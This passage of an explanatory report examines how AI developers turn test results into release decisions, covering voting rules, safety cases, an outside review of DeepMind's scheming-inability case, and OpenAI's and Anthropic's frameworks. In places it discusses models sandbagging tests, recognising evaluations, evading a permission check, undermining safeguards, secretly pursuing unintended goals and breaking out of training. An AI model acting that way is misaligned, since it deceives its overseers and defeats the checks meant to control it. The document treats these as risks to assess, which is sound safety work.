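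The protocol applies the same order to company decisions such as acquisitions. In a release decision, the leaders would first agree on the criteria. Each testing team would then end its report with a rating of how strongly its own evidence counts for or against release, leaving aside how important the topic is and what the other teams found. At the meeting, the leaders would consider one criterion at a time and accept or change the team's rating, first individually and then as a group. Nobody would comment on the release as a whole until all the ratings were on display. However, a deal-breaker, such as proof that a safeguard does not work, could end the meeting early.

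Comparisons can make the ratings more consistent. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol rates a company's founders by asking which of the founders it already knows are similar in quality. AI assessors could similarly ask whether a new model is closer to last year's models or to the one they had to restrict.

Rating criteria separately is a drawback when they interact. Under this method, the alignment team would rate Model A 90 for misaligned action without considering its 30 for monitoring, so someone has to raise the connection in the final discussion. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights partly so that decision-makers can take such interactions into account.

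Their other reason for avoiding a formula is that executives reject weights as too mechanical. A company might refuse a formula for that reason, but this doesn't show that it would decide better without one. Kahneman's army result supports using both a formula and judgment, so a developer could reasonably display the average next to the separate ratings before the final discussion.

Dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones. In 2019, much less evidence supported the protocol for company decisions. The venture capital firm said the protocol saved time and led to some distinctly better investments, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review, measuring the effect would take years.

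### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Leaders who judge each part separately may find that their conclusions are inconsistent. Suppose three reviewers vote, and the developer releases a model only if it is aligned and its safeguards hold.

| | Do the safeguards hold? | Is the model aligned? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
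| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for release and rejecting the release. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule treating all voters alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers for every possible set of individual views.

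The developer therefore has to choose what to vote on. It will release the model if it votes on each of the two conditions separately and combines the results, but not if it votes only on release. When both conditions are necessary, voting on release is always at least as cautious, because everyone who votes for release must accept both conditions, so a majority for release implies a majority for each condition.

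More caution is not automatically better. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| True state of the model | Chance of release, voting on the parts | Chance of release, voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| Fails one condition | 9% | 7% |
| Fails both | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the parts releases more of the sound models but also more of the flawed ones. Suppose every flawed model fails exactly one condition, and releasing one does ten times as much harm as releasing a sound model does good. Voting on the parts is better when fewer than about 29% of candidate models are flawed. If the harm is 100 times the good, that figure drops to about 4%.

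The advantage reverses when either of two conditions is enough to justify release. A developer might release a model if it lacks a dangerous capability or if its safeguards would contain that capability. Suppose Reviewer 1 believes only that the capability is absent, Reviewer 2 believes only that the safeguards would work, and Reviewer 3 believes neither. Two of the three vote for release, although a majority rejects each reason. Voting on each condition separately is more cautious here because it blocks release unless most reviewers accept the same reason for it.

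A better solution may be to avoid yes-or-no votes until the end. In the original example, suppose each "yes" means 90% confidence and each "no" means 40%. The average confidence is then about 73% that the safeguards hold and 73% that the model is aligned. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is about 54%. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for releasing a safe model and −100 for releasing a dangerous one, the developer would need about 91% to justify release, so the group is too doubtful even though a majority voted "yes" on both questions.

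### How medicines regulators chose

Drug regulators also have to weigh benefits and harms and reach one decision on whether to approve a drug. In 2009, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a project to find out whether formal methods would help, and tested multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) models with national regulators. Assessors scored and weighted the good and bad effects of a drug and its comparator, then varied the weights to see which disagreements affected the conclusion.

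The project considered a full model most useful in difficult cases, where whether a drug's benefits outweighed its harms depended on how important assessors judged each effect to be. It did not recommend one for every drug. For general use, it proposed an effects table, which EMA later added to its standard assessment reports. The table lists the main good and bad effects in their own units, with results for the drug and the comparison group and a note on how strong the evidence is. It is a dashboard, a display that shows results side by side without combining them.

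An AI developer could use the same layout. In this invented example, the new model's predecessor takes the place of the comparison group.

| Effect | Unit | New model | Predecessor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past the filter | Per 100 attackers in a week | 18 | 25 | Only 12 attackers, none with inside knowledge |
| Model evades a permission check | Per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 3 | The model often recognised the test |
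| Filter blocks harmless requests | % of harmless requests | 4 | 2 | Large sample of real requests |

The last column may matter most here, and it would be the easiest to lose in a single score. The new model looks safer on both dangers, but the evidence for each improvement is weaker than the evidence that customers will find the model more annoying.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in rejecting a single score. In a 2013 plan, it adopted a framework with five headings: the condition the drug treats, current treatment options, benefit, risk, and risk management. Under each, reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. A written summary then explains how these led to the decision. Reviewers can still use quantitative analysis of particular benefits or risks.

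The FDA objected that a full model requires numerical weights that are debatable at best, and that outsiders would find it harder to see the judgements behind them. Supporters of scores usually argue the opposite, that written weights are easier to challenge. Both arguments can be right. Readers can recalculate a weighted score but may not learn why benefit received a weight of 0.6. The FDA's summary gives reasons, but readers can't calculate how much each one counted.

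The comparison with AI is limited because drug regulators usually have controlled trials in the kind of patients who will take the drug, while AI developers have no evidence as good about the effects of a release. The two agencies also base their arguments on transparency and practicality, rather than on measured differences in patient outcomes between the two methods.

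## How does a safety case combine evidence into one conclusion?

The FDA asks its reviewers to write down the reasons for a decision. A safety case goes further and sets out the reasons as an argument, so that a reader can see which evidence supports which claim and what the conclusion depends on. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. They are new in frontier AI, although some developers' frameworks call for them, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about them as "nascent".

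### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "releasing this model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". It breaks that claim into sub-claims that would together establish it, then breaks those down further until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, such as a test result.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented example in which a company claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The company argues that monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and they would then shut the model down within one more. The total is seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the paper has to state that assumption too.

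A safety case must also explain why its evidence supports each claim. A successful shutdown drill supports the claim about shutting the model down only if the drill resembled a real emergency. If staff would hesitate under real pressure, the drill shows much less. Safety engineers call a reason the argument may fail a defeater. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a record of a real shutdown that took three days. Others cast doubt on the evidence, such as a faulty clock in the drill, or on whether the evidence supports the claim, such as an unrealistic drill.

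### A case for releasing Model A

Suppose a developer wants to release Model A to 40 vetted companies for six months. The model scored 90 in three areas and 30 in monitoring. The developer's top claim is that the release poses no unacceptable risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and an unacceptable risk as a chance above 1 in 1,000. The developer then argues for five sub-claims, each necessary for the top claim.

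| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are very unlikely to cause severe harm with the model | Experts got little useful help with biological or cyber attacks | An attacker could combine it with another model |
| The model is very unlikely to cause severe harm by its own actions | It rarely misbehaved in tests, it works only on isolated copies of customers' systems, and a person approves every change | It may have recognised the tests, and busy staff may approve changes without reading them |
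| Outsiders are very unlikely to get hold of the model | Hired hackers failed to steal it | They had only two weeks |
| No other route to severe harm is likely enough to matter | Outside specialists searched for others | They all came from the same field |
| The developer could withdraw the model in time if any of this changed | In a drill, staff cut off all 40 companies within two hours | Staff may hesitate when real customers would lose service |

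The developer deals with A's weak monitoring under the second claim. Overseers can't easily follow what A is doing, so the developer limits what A can access and has a person check its work. A reader who thinks those limits are too weak can still see what is supposed to make up for the monitoring score of 30. In the plain average, A's high scores for biology and cyber misuse make up for it, even though neither makes A any easier to stop. A safety case can also let a strength make up for a weakness, but the developer has to explain why it does.

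The developer also doesn't need a common scale, because each result only has to support its own claim. The biology team can report expert ratings, and the drill can produce a time in hours. If any of the five claims fails, so does the top claim, much as a model fails under pass-or-fail thresholds if it misses one. A safety case still involves the value judgements that the weights of a score contain, mostly in its definitions of severe harm and unacceptable risk. A successful case for Model A would not show whether A is safer than B, because B might have a successful case too.

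A safety case falls between early and late aggregation. The people who write it combine the findings by judgement rather than a preset formula, but they do so before senior leaders see the result. Leaders can weigh the findings again if they read the whole argument, but they learn little more from the top claim alone than from a pass-or-fail result.

### How sure should a reader be?

Confidence in a safety case is separate from the level of risk stated in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. Similarly, a reader might be 95% confident in the argument that Model A's chance of causing severe harm is at most 1 in 1,000.

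The other 5% is the chance that the argument is wrong. In that case, the model may still be safe, but the reader no longer has a reason to believe the 1 in 1,000 limit. Suppose the chance of severe harm would then be 10%. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. This is six times the limit, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Confidence in the top claim depends on confidence in everything below it. Suppose the reader is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims about Model A. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the reader doesn't know how the doubts are related, that chance could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

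| How the five doubts are related | Chance that all five claims are true |
|---|---|
| No two are ever right together | 75% |
| Independent | 77% |
| All right or all wrong together | 95% |

The five 5% doubts lower confidence the most, by 25 percentage points, when each covers a different situation. They lower it the least, by 5 points, when a single problem, such as a dishonest testing team, lies behind all five.

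*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied its two ways of calculating confidence. The product method multiplies the confidence in each part, which assumes the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the doubts are related, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that it also assumes independence.

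They tried both methods on the seven-day shutdown claim, which has seven parts, counting its assumptions. They made up the confidence levels, including only 60% for detecting the attack within a day. The product method gave about 20% for the whole claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. A full safety case is much larger, and one with 100 necessary parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach the same 95%.

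These methods can also penalise developers for stating their assumptions, because every necessary claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. A developer that writes down an assumption gets a lower total than one that leaves it unsaid, even though both arguments depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts raise the total by hand to reward a more careful argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make results harder to reproduce or compare.

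Confidence in a claim can increase if the developer has more than one way to support it. Suppose either of two safeguards would be enough to prevent a harm, and a reader is 80% sure that each works. The chance that at least one works is 96% if they fail independently, but only 80% if they always fail together. Overlapping tests can also fail together.

### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Graydon and Holloway studied methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that the methods work. According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway found that supporters usually illustrated a method with an example instead of testing it in an experiment or against past cases. Some methods could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

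Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid these problems because analysts attach probabilities only after checking the argument's logic and evidence, and because the calculation is deliberately cautious. But they accept that the absolute figure for a top claim means little, and they recommend using the figures only for comparison, for example to choose between two versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most. This use is reasonable, but it does not provide the number a release decision would need. A cautious calculation also does not show that cases rated at 95% are right 95% of the time.

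People who work with safety cases seem to share these concerns. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 of them. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. The study also describes an alternative, which is to count how many defeaters (doubts that could undermine the case) have been resolved. A team that has resolved seven of the nine it knows about reports "seven out of nine". This count is easy to understand, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A reviewer who finds three more doubts would also lower the score to seven out of 12, although the model would be exactly as safe as before.

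Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to make the estimates more reproducible by having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, which they ran ten times. Similar answers across runs would show that the method is consistent, but not that it is accurate. In the ransomware study described earlier, some estimates from human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten.

They still think the exercise is useful, because estimating confidence forces a team to find the weak parts of its argument. They suggest prioritizing doubts by how much each could weaken the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. For executives without a technical background, they prefer diagrams to text. Leaders would learn more from a diagram that marked the second claim about Model A as the weakest than from "77% confident".

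### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

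Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents, including DeepMind's safety framework and the model's public summary. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on their draft. The reviewers did not have a description of the system and its surroundings, or the hazard and risk analyses that engineers in other safety-critical industries normally produce.

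Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, which reduced the risk of groupthink. The team then checked the argument's scope and logic, mapped ways the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards finding it safe.

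The reviewers found the top claim unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which could make it more capable.

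Their strongest objection was to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anything like expert stealth.

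Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could cause such harm on purpose. But the CrowdStrike incident casts doubt on DeepMind's supporting claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for that claim, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

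The reviewers also judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before testing, a reader is 80% sure that a model lacks the stealth ability, and that a model without it would fail the tests 99% of the time. The model fails. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the reader can now be about 99% sure that this one lacks it. If a model with the ability would often hide it and fail 40% of the time, the reader can be only about 91% sure from the same result.

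The reviewers tried a formal version of this reasoning and found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they left the numbers out of their main findings because the inputs were too subjective. Sandbagging could also weaken both halves of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind argued that lacking either kind of ability would be enough to prevent severe harm, but a model that hid its abilities might fail both sets of tests even if it had both kinds of ability.

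DeepMind had listed several defeaters and said the case would still hold in the near future. However, it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable, and the reviewers argued that nobody could properly accept a risk without this information. They also said that no set of tests on a model whose inner workings are unknown could, by itself, justify such a high-stakes deployment. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators and companies also look at how an organisation designs, checks and runs its systems.

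Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues recommend clearer claims, more realistic tests and an explicit treatment of sandbagging, but they report no changes by DeepMind in response. Many of their concerns came up on the first reading, so a fairly short review might find many of the problems in a safety case. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have returned the case early and asked for what was missing.

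The review may be too harsh on the paper. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and its weak points. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a release decision or written it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a release decision. Some of their complaints were about departures from the notation of Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-created, but their objections about stealth and severe harm don't depend on the notation.

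### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A model can cause harm before release, for example by breaking out of its training environment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier run of this kind continues.

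Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". The company says each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noted in 2025 that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI developers had no such standard and had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

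Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn describes OpenAI's procedure for a training run's safety case in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"). The safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond before the case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check that the argument is valid. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI should start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

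OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. The dissent report is a sensible addition because leaders see an opposing argument even if nobody in the meeting wants to make one. But if safety cases are still an aspiration, leaders will sometimes have to approve a run based on an argument they know is incomplete, and the strictness of the guidelines will then depend on which gaps the leaders accept.

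### Writing a case for a decision already made

A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about its models after several releases without a disaster.

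Even a team that takes the work seriously may suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that developers who want to show that a model lacks cyber skills may choose tests unlikely to reveal those skills. A team writing a safety case also has more freedom than it would with a fixed formula, because it writes the claims. If it can't show that a model gives attackers no significant help, it might claim instead that the model gives no more help than models already on the market, the same loose baseline that can weaken a risk threshold.

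Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case will be biased, and propose that others argue against them, as a prosecutor argues against a defence lawyer in court. The team first looks for flaws in its own case, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues outside the team then challenge it, followed by people outside the company. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

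The comparison with a court is only partly reassuring. A prosecutor can usually obtain the important evidence, and the judge works for neither side. But DeepMind's reviewers had mainly public documents, and a company that appoints its own challengers still controls who approves the case. Opposing biases are likely to correct each other only when both sides have enough information, time and skill.

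Writing down the defeaters is another protection. Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it targets and every claim above it unsupported. The safety case's authors then have to resolve the doubt, change the system or the argument, or explicitly assess the remaining risk and get someone to accept it. This makes it hard to hide a known problem, but it also gives authors a reason not to list defeaters. A developer could reduce that temptation by having someone outside the team keep the list.

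Developers should also update the safety case after release. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues want them to state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it. This is especially important for DeepMind's argument, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, so developers are trying to improve them. Setting these conditions in advance also makes it harder to defend an old decision after the facts have changed.

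Updating works only if someone notices the change. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe how developers can't test for cyberattacks that nobody has thought of, so they promise to watch for them after release. If the monitoring might not work, someone has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit the damage and recover from it. For Model A, the claim most worth retesting would then be the fifth, that the developer could withdraw the model in time.

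## What rules do frontier AI developers follow when they combine results?

For most releases, developers rely on published frameworks rather than full safety cases to get from test results to a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both began in 2023 with fairly strict rules. OpenAI now uses more judgement to decide what its results mean, and Anthropic also uses more to decide how to respond to its results.

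### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. This limit applied to the rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could bring a model within the limit by adding protections.

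If one model rated medium in all four categories and another rated low in three and high in the fourth, OpenAI could release only the first. The worst rating decided the outcome, as in a scoring formula that takes the minimum. Staff used their judgement earlier, when they chose the rating for each category.

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in April 2025 because, according to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they played no part in how the company carried out its safety work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that nearly every new model would be at least medium, but defends the old levels because they made it easier to think about how dangerous different models were. With only High and Critical left, a model just below High gets the same result as one far below it. OpenAI still promises to publish test results for major releases,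 so a careful reader can partly tell such models apart.

### How OpenAI reaches a finding

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

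Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Persuasion does not, so OpenAI now handles it outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI describes a High and a Critical threshold in words for each tracked category. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if, for example, it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. No test measures either effect directly.

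OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability being tested. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders who recommend what to do. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and stop there. Otherwise, it can accept that the model has the capability or order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

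The final finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, rather than a fixed rule. The preset scores mainly serve to screen models so that experts can focus on those most likely to be dangerous.

Following the automated tests with a deep dive reduces false alarms but gives a dangerous model two chances to pass, as does a rule that requires two failed tests. Suppose the automated tests flag 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, and a deep dive on each flagged model then reaches the right answer 90% of the time. False alarms fall from 40% to 4%, but the share of dangerous models that OpenAI misses rises from 5% to 14.5%. Most of those misses come from the deep dive, which has no preset rule.

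OpenAI's framework also has rules for doubtful results and for findings that can change how much evidence other findings need. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. If a model is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards has to hold anyway.

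### When are OpenAI's safeguards good enough?

Once a model crosses a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. They decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a level it has to reach. They record the results in a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk and any important limits of the evidence.

The report resembles a small safety case. On the risk from malicious users, OpenAI might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitors would catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. On the risk from a misaligned model, it might claim that the model can't act on its own for long enough or lacks access to the systems it would need.

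The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It weighs the model's capabilities, the possible harms, the evidence about safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release terms.

OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds version 2 clearer than the original about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that it generally sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the final test, because two groups could read the same report, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. The framework still bars OpenAI from releasing a High model without finding that this test is met,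 and OpenAI promises to record the reviewing group's reasoning and publish its own reasons for release.

Version 2 has no step for judging the total risk across categories. A model that is barely acceptable on biology, cyber and self-improvement passes just as one that is barely acceptable on only one of them does.

### The Critical level and a promised rewrite

OpenAI set a stricter rule for Critical models. It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

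In August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Two weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient under the framework. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but it does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026.

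The August announcement included a new rule for training that combines judgement with a fixed default. If monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

People still judge the evidence under this rule, but doubt leads to a pause. A release rule could likewise delay the launch until the reviewers are satisfied. Version 2 comes close to this, because the Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends deployment.

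### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was built on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded certain capabilities, it would require a stricter AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about future models.

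The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 2.0 relaxed the testing rules in October 2024, replacing prespecified tests with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, the "6× buffer", because the science could not support a precise figure. In a log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it had relied partly on "rough predictions".

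Version 2.0 also introduced reports that gathered all the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, which Anthropic expected to give decision-makers a more complete picture of the risk. This moved the finding from early towards late aggregation, but the required response stayed fairly firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels.

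By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible approach when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company does some of the extra safety work either way.

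### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Two weeks later, version 3.0 loosened the "then" as well. One of Anthropic's three main reasons was a "zone of ambiguity" in which it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

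Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments moved slowly and put more emphasis on competitiveness, and Anthropic's uncertainty weakened its case for joint action.

The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. It instead separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

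### How Anthropic combines results now

The policy has changed four times since then. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the latest version listed was 3.4, from July.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps capability thresholds but pairs each one with an argument developers should be able to make, rather than a fixed list of controls. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, but says it can't guarantee safety on its own for models that automate AI research.

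Every three to six months, Anthropic combines the evidence in a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones. For each threat, it assesses the risk left after safeguards and discusses whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has no formula for any of these judgements, and no number that marks an unacceptable risk.

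A developer can combine a lot of evidence when assessing a single threat. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It supports this with four claims, none stronger than "unlikely". The claims are based on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

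Several moderate arguments that a model is safe can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument divides those odds by three. Four independent arguments reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves naturally in tests, they may count as only one argument, which reduces the chance to about 8%.

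Anthropic's last step is compensatory, because its risk-benefit determination allows large benefits to make up for a higher risk. OpenAI does not list benefits among the inputs to its judgement on safeguards. One reason to include them is that a model might prevent far more harm than it could plausibly cause. Another is that executives probably think about benefits anyway, so it helps to have their reasoning in writing.

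The drawback is that an optimistic estimate of the benefits loosens the safety standard. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, release was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was below about 9%. If the company doubles its estimated gain to 20, the cut-off rises to about 17%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. The company also earns money from the benefits, while many of the people at risk may get nothing.

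### A threshold with a number in it

One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds, for automated research, looks quite precise. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees the pace of AI progress double, or expects it to, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, AI normally becomes nine times better in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together. At double speed, it would make two years of progress in one year and become 81 times better.

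Even so, Anthropic had to revise the threshold's wording in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that AI tools speeding up research would not meet the threshold if other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Applying it takes judgement as well. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the investor statement is about where the research is heading. But a reader who saw only one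 of them could easily be misled.

### Does flexibility weaken the commitment?

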